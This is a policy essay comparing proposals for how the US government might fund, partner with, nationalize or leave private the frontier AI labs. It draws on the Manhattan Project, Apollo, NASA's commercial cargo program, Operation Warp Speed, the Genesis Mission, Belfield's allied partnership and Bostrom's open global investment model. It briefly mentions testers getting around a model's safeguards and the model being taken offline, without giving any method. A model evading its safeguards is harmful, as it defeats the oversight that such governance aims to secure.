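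But as of December 2026, the project itself hasn't started. The leading labs still compete with one another, their researchers haven't moved to a guarded site, and Congress hasn't appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government has used powers it already had, as when an export order took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Aschenbrenner's forecast covers two more years, so it could still come true.

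Aschenbrenner's account of how a government project would come about looks weaker than his dates. He compared the coming change to March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP to deal with Covid-19, but so far the state's role in AI has grown one measure at a time. He did expect the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with uranium research, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. He worried that officials would take over only at the end, after the secrets had been stolen and with no time left to build a working organization. Adding powers one by one doesn't remove that worry, because none of them creates a team that could run a training program.

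### Ackerman's demand for expropriation

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, agrees that AI is a weapon of mass destruction. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an October 2026 column for the news site Zeteo, he directs this argument at its owners. His first example is a draft bill promoted by Anthropic that would have regulators block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to hurt up to 50 people at a time. That is uncharitable, because a threshold for blocking releases doesn't excuse harm below it, but Anthropic was still proposing the terms on which the government could block Anthropic's own products.

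Ackerman also cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Outsiders can't see into the labs, so they can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or help to inflate share prices before the companies go public. Ackerman doesn't try to decide. He thinks the owners shouldn't control the technology whether they are risking human extinction or committing fraud. He also objects that investors expect to earn their money back by replacing office workers.

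In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should nationalize AI companies without paying their owners. He was replying to the many readers who thought he was proposing a bailout. France, by contrast, paid large sums to the owners of the industries it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman calls nationalization a "sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the law the government could use.

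Ackerman's *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars in November 2025, explains how the government could take control of AI companies. Ackerman expected the AI bubble to burst and the companies to ask for public money, arguing that national security depended on them. The government could accept that claim and use it against them. As a priority customer under the Defense Production Act, it could set contract rates "just pennies shy of confiscatory". It could also put failing companies into receivership, under an appointed manager, and give the military operational control of their data centers. The companies would then have to go to court to undo the takeover. Ackerman acknowledges that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952 and that Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse the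 next year. He hopes that Congress will restore the power or that a different Court will be more accommodating.

This settles only one of the three tasks, production, which would pass to the state along with the data centers. Ackerman acknowledges that he has no full program, and he doesn't explain who would train the next model or correct and retire the existing ones. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders come closer to an answer. They would turn labs that fail in the market into national laboratories under democratic control. Since private contractors run most of the existing national laboratories, many of the same researchers could in principle keep working under a new owner. Senator Bernie Sanders makes a milder demand in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

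Ackerman objects to AI companies "embedding" themselves in the security state, yet he would rely on the Pentagon and the president's emergency powers to take them over. He hopes the takeover could start a wider conversion of military industry to civilian work, but the president who seized the labs would decide what to do with them and could keep them for war and surveillance. Other socialists have noticed this problem. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that public ownership doesn't by itself guarantee democracy, and describes workers whose jobs AI threatens as quite possibly the largest stakeholders in the technology. Aschenbrenner doesn't face the problem in the same form because he trusts the existing chain of command. Ackerman writes of "what passes for democracy in the United States", so he needs a new way to make the state answer to the public, and he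 hasn't proposed one.

### Chessen and Martell's Apollo program

The civilian version of a national project is based on a different view, that AGI is a general-purpose technology. Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, take this view in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They accept that AGI matters greatly for defense, but call the idea of a "wonder weapon" that wins by merely existing dangerous and misguided. In their view, the country that applies AI best across its whole economy will gain most, and secrecy gets in the way of that.

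They also think that a secret military program would make the public lose trust in AI. They cite nuclear power, which they say has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public support because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. Aschenbrenner cites the same industry as a success, saying that a government weapons project led to flourishing private power plants until environmentalists shut them down. The history doesn't clearly favor either side. High construction costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also hurt the industry, and neither resulted from the Army's secrecy in the 1940s.

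Chessen and Martell also object to the Manhattan model because the United States might lose the race it starts. Training larger models takes enormous amounts of computing capacity and electricity, and China is very good at building infrastructure. They cite Chinese plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and say that China is expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls on chips help, but China can partly make up for them by using larger numbers of older chips and running the chips it has more efficiently.

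The program they propose has seven parts:

- **Diffusion.** The government would pay for AI education and set up local offices that help small businesses adopt AI, like the extension offices that advise farmers. Industries would get shared tools and infrastructure.
- **Civilian applications.** Federal money would go to measurable uses such as personalized teaching, health care, better public services and cyber defense, with states and civil society adapting them locally.
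- **Alternative research.** Companies invest mostly in generative AI built on the transformer, the design behind current language models. The state would fund other approaches, partly in case China finds a better one first.
- **Safety and security research.** The authors expected the cost of training a single model to reach perhaps $100 billion by 2027, which would make models national assets worth protecting from theft. The government would work with companies on testing for national security threats.
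- **Data.** A national collection would include data from robots acting in the physical world and records of how human experts solve hard problems.
- **Energy.** The program would expand electricity production quickly, particularly nuclear fission, and use AI to improve power plants and the grid.
- **Diplomacy.** American officials would present AGI as a peaceful scientific effort, to avoid provoking a military race with China.

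Most of this would help whoever builds frontier models, and very little of it addresses who should build them. Chessen and Martell don't propose a merger, a government laboratory or a state share in the companies, so private firms would presumably keep developing and producing the models, with the benefit of public data and cheaper power. The state would take on some maintenance through its work on safety and preventing theft, but Chessen and Martell don't say whether officials could stop a release or order a company to retire a model.

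Their program borrows Apollo's openness, scholarships and public purpose, but they describe no agency that would direct the companies and judge their work as NASA did. They also make Apollo sound more peaceful than it was, since both the United States and the Soviet Union understood it as a race. The Chinese government would probably judge an American AGI program by its chips and military customers, however the White House described it.

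Better AI education and more power plants would leave Aschenbrenner's fears largely unaddressed, because they would not settle who should command a private lab's model if it could overthrow a government. Chessen and Martell can leave that question open because they expect AGI's power to spread through the economy, with no single organization holding a decisive share. The main factual disagreement between the two versions is how fast and how widely that power will spread.

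### The Genesis Mission

The United States has a national AI project that officials compare to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's accompanying release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names Apollo as the inspiration. Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked both projects in the Department of Energy's launch announcement.

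Its purpose is to speed up science with AI. Trump told the energy secretary to build a shared platform connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, robotic laboratories and AI agents that can test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order also calls for "domain-specific foundation models", large models trained for a field such as materials science or biology. Officials also had to write policies on who would own inventions from work with outside partners.

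The order had no defined budget, as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* reported, and came amid large cuts to federal research grants. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) describes a first set of awards that December. They included 14 projects in robotics and laboratory automation, 37 for preparing scientific data and developing models from it, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium. The consortium is to build "self-improving AI models" for science, engineering and energy, and is the closest Genesis comes to having its own model-building program.

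The Energy Department selected the largest group of projects, 278 in all, on July 22, 2026. It chose them from more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies make up a larger share of the participating institutions, at 157 of 342. The department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw any selection. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that $293 million in research funding is available.

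The biggest of these awards, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, a nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory. The project aims to halve both the time needed to develop reactors and the cost of running them, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

On the same day, the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges that include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, veterans' health, decades of data from space telescopes and faster design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. In October the Department of Energy announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million and six first-phase projects in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards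 to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and it put the first year's total at 297 projects. The new winners include a simulation of a fusion device and a shared system for running particle accelerators. The announcement's title could mislead a casual reader, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and none of the awards is for building AI that far exceeds people.

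Some of the $5 billion may replace other research spending. E&E News described the funding as one of the clearest signs of an effort to steer federal science money toward AI projects and individual researchers. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Darío Gil, the under secretary of energy who directs Genesis, pushed back in November on reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Even if all of the money were new, the whole commitment would equal only about a twentieth of one year's spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Chessen and Martell estimate that each project consumed a share of GDP equal to about $100 billion a year today.

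Companies supply the general-purpose models. The Genesis Mission Consortium consists of all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations. Its members have pledged more than $800 million in support, including computing credits, cloud services, staff expertise and access to foundation models, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Researchers who win awards use these models through the platform. The government is a customer for frontier models, though one with unusual data. The order does not give it ownership of the companies' weights or a say over what they train and release.

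Ackerman has called Genesis a way of handing public data to AI companies for training. The order lets companies work with federal data but requires vetting, security rules and data-use agreements, so how much they gain depends on terms that officials had to write afterward. Genesis fits Chessen and Martell's program better. It funds civilian applications, scientific data and research outside the companies' main interests, and like their program it leaves the frontier labs alone.

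Genesis could still matter to a later frontier project. Under the executive order, the platform's computers should be able to support large-scale model training, and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories already have secure sites and staff with security clearances. But the laboratories lack the people who train frontier models and the enormous computing capacity those people use. The AI companies have both, so a government that wanted to turn Genesis into Aschenbrenner's project would first have to bargain with them or compel them to cooperate.

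## The case for a staged public-private partnership

Supporters of a partnership prefer to bargain with the companies. The state can offer public money, guaranteed purchases, faster permits for power plants and protection from foreign spies, and in return ask for security, oversight and a share of the benefits. The two sides can start with one limited piece of work and use the result to decide whether to attempt a bigger one, without settling the final arrangement in advance.

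The usual tool is a fixed-price milestone contract. The state pays set sums as the company reaches agreed results. The company therefore bears the risk of cost overruns, which the state mostly carried under Apollo's cost-plus contracts. The company keeps its staff, shareholders and working habits. If it fails, the state loses only what it has paid for completed milestones. NASA tried this with cargo spacecraft in 2006, and the US government used several variants for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

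### NASA's commercial cargo program

In 2005 NASA expected to retire the Space Shuttle in about five years and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. It set aside $500 million to help companies develop cargo spacecraft that the companies would own. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler and Wright, 2014), NASA's history of the program, describes the agency's new role as that of an investor and adviser. Companies chose their own designs, and NASA closely checked only whether they met the requirements for approaching and docking with the station safely. There were hundreds of these requirements, while a typical NASA space system has to meet many thousands.

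NASA chose two companies in August 2006. SpaceX was four years old, and Rocketplane Kistler was trying to finish a reusable rocket that an earlier company had mostly built before running out of money. SpaceX's agreement was worth $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler's was worth $207 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013). The agreements set milestones, each with a date, criteria for success and a payment. Some milestones were technical, such as a design review. Others required the company to raise private money, because NASA did not intend to pay the full cost.

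Rocketplane Kistler passed its first technical reviews on schedule but couldn't find enough investors. It had to raise $500 million by May 2007. NASA extended the deadline to July, when the company had only $300 million, and ended the agreement on October 18 after paying $32.1 million. Four days later NASA opened a new competition, and in February 2008 it signed an agreement with Orbital Sciences worth up to $170 million. NASA lost so little because it had deliberately kept payments small until the private money was in place. It could also drop one partner because another, SpaceX, was still working.

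The failed company blamed NASA, which had refused to promise to buy any flights. Investors knew of no other reliable customer. The program's manager, Alan Lindenmoyer, accepted much of this criticism. In a paper that Hackler and Wright reprint, he advised NASA not to expect companies to raise money on financial markets unless it was willing to commit to buying their services. In December 2008, before either remaining partner had flown its cargo spacecraft, NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth $3.5 billion for 20 supply missions.

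Both partners succeeded, though each ran more than two years late. SpaceX reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital in September 2013. SpaceX had put in $454 million to the government's $396 million, and Orbital $590 million to the government's $425 million. The government's savings are uncertain. NASA's cost model had estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the agency's usual way would cost between $443 million and about $4 billion. The actual cost was about $400 million, so the saving was somewhere between about 10% and 90%.

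The prices also weren't entirely fixed. In fiscal year 2011 NASA added new milestones, including a separate test flight of Orbital's rocket, which brought SpaceX's agreement to $396 million and Orbital's to $288 million. Under the separate supply contracts, Orbital was on course to receive up to 70% of the money for six of its eight missions before it had flown a demonstration. The NASA Office of Inspector General thought this was far too early and questioned about $150 million of the payments. NASA replied that waiting to build the hardware would have been riskier than paying for it early. That may well have been true, since the station needed supplies, but milestone contracts are less effective when the customer can't do without the supplier, because it is then hard to withhold payment.

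### Operation Warp Speed

The federal vaccine program of 2020 went further in backing competitors. The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services supported six companies using three kinds of vaccine technology. They ordered an initial 100 million doses from each company, 600 million in all, for an estimated $12.8 billion, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a 2021 audit by the Government Accountability Office. Vaccines generally take ten years or more to develop. To shorten this, the government paid some companies to expand production while trials were still running. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) calls such investment "at-risk" because the vaccines might not have worked.

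Three of the six vaccines had emergency authorization by the end of February 2021. A month later the other three still did not, and Sanofi's had not started its final trials. By then health workers had given about 148 million doses of the three authorized vaccines. If the government had picked only one company in the spring of 2020, it might have picked one of the slower ones.

Officials negotiated different terms with each company. Pfizer took no federal money for development. It agreed to sell 100 million doses for $19.50 each, to be paid only after regulators had authorized the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. If Pfizer had abandoned the vaccine because of bad safety or efficacy data, the government could have left the deal without paying. Moderna needed cash sooner. It received $430 million in April for clinical trials and other development work. In August it received a contract for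 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with payments for milestones it could reach before authorization. The contract paid another $3 a dose if regulators authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021, which they did six weeks before the deadline. The government also held options on 400 million more doses.

The government gained more rights over the companies that had taken more of its money. The five companies other than Pfizer let officials into their factories to watch production and spot problems. They also accepted an unusual intellectual property clause, which required a company that stopped making its vaccine by choice or went bankrupt to license the formula and know-how so that another manufacturer could supply the government. Pfizer refused, and officials told GAO that they had little leverage because the government had not helped develop its vaccine. Officials also doubted how useful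 the clause would be in an emergency, since a new manufacturer would need the right plant and people. The clause didn't apply if a company had quality problems or couldn't make enough vaccine.

Both programs had a clear test of success. A spacecraft had to reach the station, and the Food and Drug Administration decided whether a vaccine was good enough to use. The United States has no agency that licenses frontier models, and researchers don't agree on what evidence would show that a very capable model is safe. The government could still write contracts that pay for results it can check, such as passing a security inspection, completing a set of outside tests or delivering a certain amount of computing capacity. But paying for benchmark scores would give companies an incentive to train for the benchmark.

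### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has published the most detailed staged plan for frontier AI. He wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. His proposed partnership would include the US government, companies from the whole supply chain and allied democracies, possibly Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies could include Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips; and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

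Cost is one reason to share the work. Belfield extrapolated from 2024 trends that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, roughly what a city of a million people needs. The investment would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Allied governments would borrow part of the money, so that several countries made similar, smaller bets. Much of the rest would come from companies and large investors, who were already willing to invest tens of billions of dollars. He thinks the US government would rather add that money to a joint project than replace it.

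The allies would also contribute things the United States can't quickly build itself. Most of the advanced chip supply chain between Nvidia's designs and American data centers runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. In principle these countries could refuse to supply an American project and start their own, which gives them some bargaining power. Belfield doubts they would do this, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defense.

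His plan has five phases:

1. **Agreement.** Members settle the funding, location and private partners of a pilot project. Other buyers will already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the members promise in advance to buy the next one.
2. **Pilot.** The partnership builds a large computing cluster and trains a frontier model on it, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training. Users in member countries reach the model over the internet, or licensed companies and agencies in each country receive copies of the weights.
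3. **Growth.** If the pilot succeeds, members pay for the next generation of chips and a larger model. They face this decision again every one to two years.
4. **Folding in.** The remaining private and national frontier projects join.
5. **Agreements with adversaries.** China stays outside because of the danger of espionage, but the partnership gives it some information about training runs and might eventually allow inspections.

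In the fourth phase, Belfield relies on the partnership's first claim on new chips to bring developers in, so he wouldn't ban anyone from training a frontier model. After using those chips for its own training run, the partnership could sell or transfer them to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. A developer that stayed out could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. The plan works only while progress depends on huge numbers of scarce chips. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that need, or if companies learned to train well on chips spread across many places.

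#### Who decides

The partnership could require unanimity, give each country one vote, or weight votes by money contributed. Belfield expects the United States to reject all of these, since they could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. Washington would more likely make the decisions after notifying or consulting the other members, who could object and, as a last resort, leave. He thinks this would make the project more careful than a secret national one, because officials would have to explain a risky training run to members who could leave.

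That protection would work better for countries than for AI companies. If the Netherlands left, it could take ASML's machines with it, and Taiwan could take TSMC. An AI lab that left in the fourth phase would lose access to the newest chips, so its threat to leave would be weak just when the partnership was most powerful.

Belfield compares the arrangement with the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied countries get levels of access that depend on what they contribute. He puts the program's initial research and development cost at $400 billion, but that figure is closer to the official estimate for developing the aircraft and buying the whole American fleet. He also notes that the program is notorious for delays and overruns.

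#### What the plan would cost

Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and an allied partnership on seven qualities. He puts the allied partnership first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. He puts the national project first on security and the private project first on feasibility, where the allied partnership comes last. The rankings are his own judgments, and he says that specialists in AI governance don't agree on the matter.

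He concedes that a partnership would be more bureaucratic than a market. It would also concentrate power by reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and everybody might then depend on a single training approach with unnoticed flaws. He wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts to prevent misuse. He adds that secrecy can cause mistakes, as when American officials in the Cold War wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles.

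Security requirements would also change the companies more than one might expect from a partnership. The cluster would be in the United States, and US security agencies would protect it. Staff would be vetted and work in secure rooms, as Aschenbrenner also expects, and some foreign researchers might not qualify. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make it much harder to hire and keep people. The partnership could therefore lose some of the speed and talent that made the companies worth working with, although a national project with the same security would have the same problem.

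### Looser plans

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed a quicker and less formal arrangement in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He wanted an AI system that could make ten years of AI research progress in one. The government would define the goal and the tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and start-ups, and coordinate computing capacity. It would also protect the companies from foreign spies, work with allies and manage what the public learns. He was certain this could produce such a system within a year.

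Laye argues that a second Manhattan Project isn't feasible, and cites a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy held with six forecasters and five policy experts. The participants were skeptical of direct government management because AI specialists mostly work for a few companies. Laye says their forecast confirms that such a project is impossible. The forecast is reasonable, but it can't confirm that. His own plan also leaves out advance purchases, the main tool of Operation Warp Speed, so it's unclear what a leading AI company would get for accepting the government's goals and tests.

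Benson Pham, who led a student chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign policy organization, makes a more structured proposal in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. He thinks the Genesis Mission lacks a way to coordinate private industry and wants Congress to charter a National AGI Consortium alongside it. The consortium would speed up power and grid connections, arrange shared computing, and pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as ways to evaluate models and understand how they work internally. Companies would match the federal money, receive it as they reached milestones, and hold a majority of the board seats.

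Pham's closest model is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip companies and the Defense Department set up in 1987, when Japan was winning the market for memory chips. The government paid about $870 million in total and the companies $863 million. SEMATECH wasn't allowed to sell chips. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after fiscal year 1996, by which time the American industry had recovered. Pham credits SEMATECH with the recovery, though a trade agreement with Japan and the rise of Korean competitors also helped American companies.

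Like SEMATECH, Pham's consortium would not develop products. Companies would keep training and releasing their own frontier models, and the government would get no new power to stop them. This makes the consortium much easier to accept than Belfield's partnership, but it would do little about a dangerous model.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with technological competition with China, uses the Warp Speed comparison to support a large government role. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* recommends several AGI projects at once, including a government cluster on a military base near Washington. A general would lead the work, as in Operation Warp Speed, and an infrastructure bank would offer loans, guarantees and equity investments to attract private money. The memo leaves officials to clarify later how the government and companies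 would divide their roles.

### Three stages, three tasks

None of these plans specifies who would be responsible for development, production and maintenance at every stage. Belfield comes closest, describing who would train, run and guard the models, but not who would repair a flawed one or decide to retire it. The table combines his phases into two stages and adds an earlier stage of ordinary purchase contracts, modeled on the vaccine and cargo programs. Entries marked "plan" follow Belfield, and those marked "inferred" fill the gaps.

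| | Stage 1: purchase contracts | Stage 2: joint pilot and growth | Stage 3: one partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Companies train their own models (inferred) | Partner companies train a shared model, while other projects continue (plan) | The partnership trains most or all of the largest models (plan) |
| Production | Companies, with reserved capacity for the state (inferred) | The partnership, or licensed bodies in member countries (plan) | The same bodies, with first claim on new chips (plan) |
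| Maintenance: security | Companies, with state help and inspections (inferred) | US security agencies guard the cluster (plan) | US security agencies guard the cluster (plan) |
| Maintenance: repair and retirement | Companies (inferred) | Partner companies, with US approval (inferred) | The partnership, under US direction (inferred) |
| How the state gets out | It stops paying at the next milestone and buys elsewhere (inferred) | It declines to fund the next cluster (plan) | It breaks up the partnership and reopens chip sales (inferred) |

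The members could move to the next stage on a fixed date, after a successful project, or when a model crosses an agreed level of risk.

Suppose testers find a way around a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. In the first stage, the company repairs its own model, and the state needs a legal order or a contract clause if it wants the model offline in the meantime. In the second stage, licensed bodies in several countries may hold copies of the weights, and the partnership has to get all of them to stop using the old version. Belfield's plan to monitor them for copying and dangerous modifications would not by itself give the partnership that power, so a treaty or license would have to include a duty to withdraw the model.

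In the third stage a single order could reach everyone, but hospitals, companies and the armed forces might have no equally good model to switch to. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, its users could turn to Anthropic's competitors. If the partnership had replaced those competitors, officials would have a strong reason to leave a flawed model running.

The last row also shows that leaving gets harder at each stage. NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler within weeks and find another company. To leave the third stage, the state would have to rebuild an industry with researchers who had spent years in one organization. A government that wanted to be able to leave more easily could stop at the second stage and reserve some chips for outside developers, but it would give up much of the security and control that the third stage offers.

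### Capture by the partners

A partnership gives companies regular access to the officials who pay and oversee them. Companies can use that access to win favorable rules, keep out smaller rivals or turn a temporary program into a permanent subsidy. Pham considers this the most serious objection to his plan. He answers it with competitive bidding, independent audits, Defense Department oversight and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to renew the consortium.

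Audits can show whether a company spent public money as agreed, but they are less useful if the board agreed to the wrong thing. Companies would control Pham's board. Company control was tolerable at SEMATECH, where the members mostly wanted better manufacturing equipment, as did the government. The interests of companies and the government could differ sharply on the safety of frontier models. A company-controlled board might choose evaluation standards that its members' models already pass.

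Pham's strategy for keeping political support also undermines the expiry date he proposes. He wants the consortium to bring work to states with power plants, defense contractors and research universities, so that their members of Congress will defend it each time it comes up for renewal. Their support would help the consortium survive a change of government, but would also help keep it running after it had stopped being useful.

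A state that paid for development and also judged the results could have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Leaving decisions on release to an agency outside the partnership, with its own engineers and no stake in the partnership's success, would be safer. NASA managed its cargo and early crew agreements with an office of 14 people, but they could call on specialists across the agency to check a company's work. An AI regulator would need similar help from people who don't work for the companies it judges.

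### Public risk and private profit

The vaccine program provides the strongest evidence for this objection. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (2023), a study in the BMJ, traced $31.9 billion in federal spending on the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines from 1985 to March 2022. According to CEPR's *Massive public investment made COVID-19 vaccines possible*, at least $2.7 billion went to developing and producing the vaccines and $29.2 billion to buying them, at an average of $20.69 a dose. Manufacturing a dose cost an estimated $1 to $3. The two companies took in more than $100 billion worldwide. In a commentary reported in CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA*, the physician Victor Roy concluded that society had carried the risk while shareholders received most of the rewards.

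These figures make the bargain look somewhat worse than it was. The manufacturing cost leaves out research, trials and failed products, and revenue isn't profit. Most of the public money bought doses that people used. Pfizer had also turned down federal development money and would have received nothing from its July 2020 contract if its vaccine had failed. The complaint fits Moderna better, because the government paid for much of its vaccine's clinical development, $954 million by March 2021 according to the Congressional Research Service. The government then paid Moderna, a newcomer to the market, a good price for the vaccine and had few rights to the underlying technology, most of which predated the program.

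Governments could ask for more in return. A contract could cap the price of later purchases, reserve computing capacity for public research or require the company to repay the money from its profits. SCSP's infrastructure bank would take equity. Each of these terms makes the deal less attractive to the leading AI companies, which can raise a great deal of private money. They may want electricity, land and protection more than cash. If so, the state would take on less financial risk, but by contributing less money it would also have less power to demand a share of the profits.

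### Dependence on a few suppliers

The state can use milestone contracts to discipline a company only if it can turn to another supplier. NASA began with two partners and replaced the one that failed, but it has since come to depend heavily on SpaceX. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, the company's head, Elon Musk, threatened to retire its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle regularly carrying astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no good way to replace Dragon.

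Frontier AI has similarly few suppliers, and its chips depend on even fewer. The state could spread its contracts among several labs, as the vaccine program did with six companies, and avoid building its systems around any one model. This would cost more, give up some of the benefits of a merged project, and leave several sets of weights to protect.

The vaccine contracts suggest another safeguard. The government could require each lab to keep a copy of its weights in a secure place, and could reserve the right to use them if the company closed or stopped supplying the model. This should work better for AI than it would have for vaccines, because anyone with enough suitable computers can run a copy without building a new factory. A copy would keep an important service going for a while, but the government would still need people who know how to repair the model or train its successor. The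 contract would therefore also have to pay some of the lab's staff to stay through a handover.

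## The case for leaving ownership with the companies

Some critics of a national project want to keep frontier AI privately owned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants investors around the world to own the companies that build AGI, and to make it hard for any government to seize them. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, thinks the government shouldn't own any part of these companies.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

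*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies build AGI under government rules, and people in almost any country can buy their shares. Current arrangements are fairly close to this. In mid-2025 Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, and large investors from friendly countries could probably have negotiated stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. The proposal mostly adds wider share sales, stronger boards and firmer protection against a takeover. Bostrom also offers the proposal as a reason to resist nationalization, which would move the industry in the opposite direction.

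His fullest example is an American company called AGI Corp. Foreign governments, even those of rival powers, could buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Its board would meet more often than usual and have its own means of checking what managers do. Ideally, nonprofits with a mission to benefit humanity would hold a significant portion of the shares.

AGI Corp might sell three classes of share. Each would bring a claim on profits, but a class A share would carry one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. The company might reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give class C shares to founders. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much a shareholder's voting power could differ from their share of the profits. If class C made up 1% of the shares and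 class A the rest, class C holders would have about 91% of the votes.

The US government would keep its power to make laws for the company. It could ban an unsafe product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards, or insist on vetting technical staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

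A later president could break those promises, so Bostrom suggests some practical obstacles. The company could keep data centers and even model weights abroad, where the US government couldn't easily seize them. Several foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centers, which would keep running only while enough of those governments sent regular signals. These are the least convincing parts of the plan, because every foreign copy of the weights would also have to be guarded against theft, and the US government is unlikely to let other countries switch off computers that its armed forces may depend on.

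### Who would benefit

Bostrom argues that an American national project would leave non-Americans, about 95.8% of the world's population, without ownership or influence. He is replying to the common assumption that a government project would represent the public better than a company would.

He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for the world's wealth, and he estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. If a fraction *p* of people divide something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project in which every American had an equal stake would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, making its ownership more unequal than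 that of stocks.

The gap is small, and the gap in control would probably disappear if AGI Corp used the share classes in the example. Bostrom expects taxes on AGI profits to spread the benefits further, but he concedes that most of the tax would by default go to the country where the company is incorporated. His figures are a good answer to anyone who thinks an American project would belong to humanity, but a weaker one to Ackerman, who objects to the power of a few American owners. Those owners would keep their shares under Bostrom's plan and might receive the ones with 1,000 votes each.

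*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a 2025 summary from the website AISafety.info, describes a related objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. He argued that the model rewards founders and early investors for making a global catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that punishing people after the fact for following existing incentives might be a bad idea. He would accept higher taxes on AI fortunes, as long as the rates didn't approach 100%.

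### Why governments might leave the company alone

Bostrom proposes that AGI companies take on political and business elites around the world as co-investors, which would give those elites a reason to oppose a seizure. Companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts sometimes do this with prominent local families. He thinks AGI companies may need this protection more than defense contractors, who protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company might make enormous profits with few employees while the public blamed it for mass unemployment, which would make it a tempting target for seizure.

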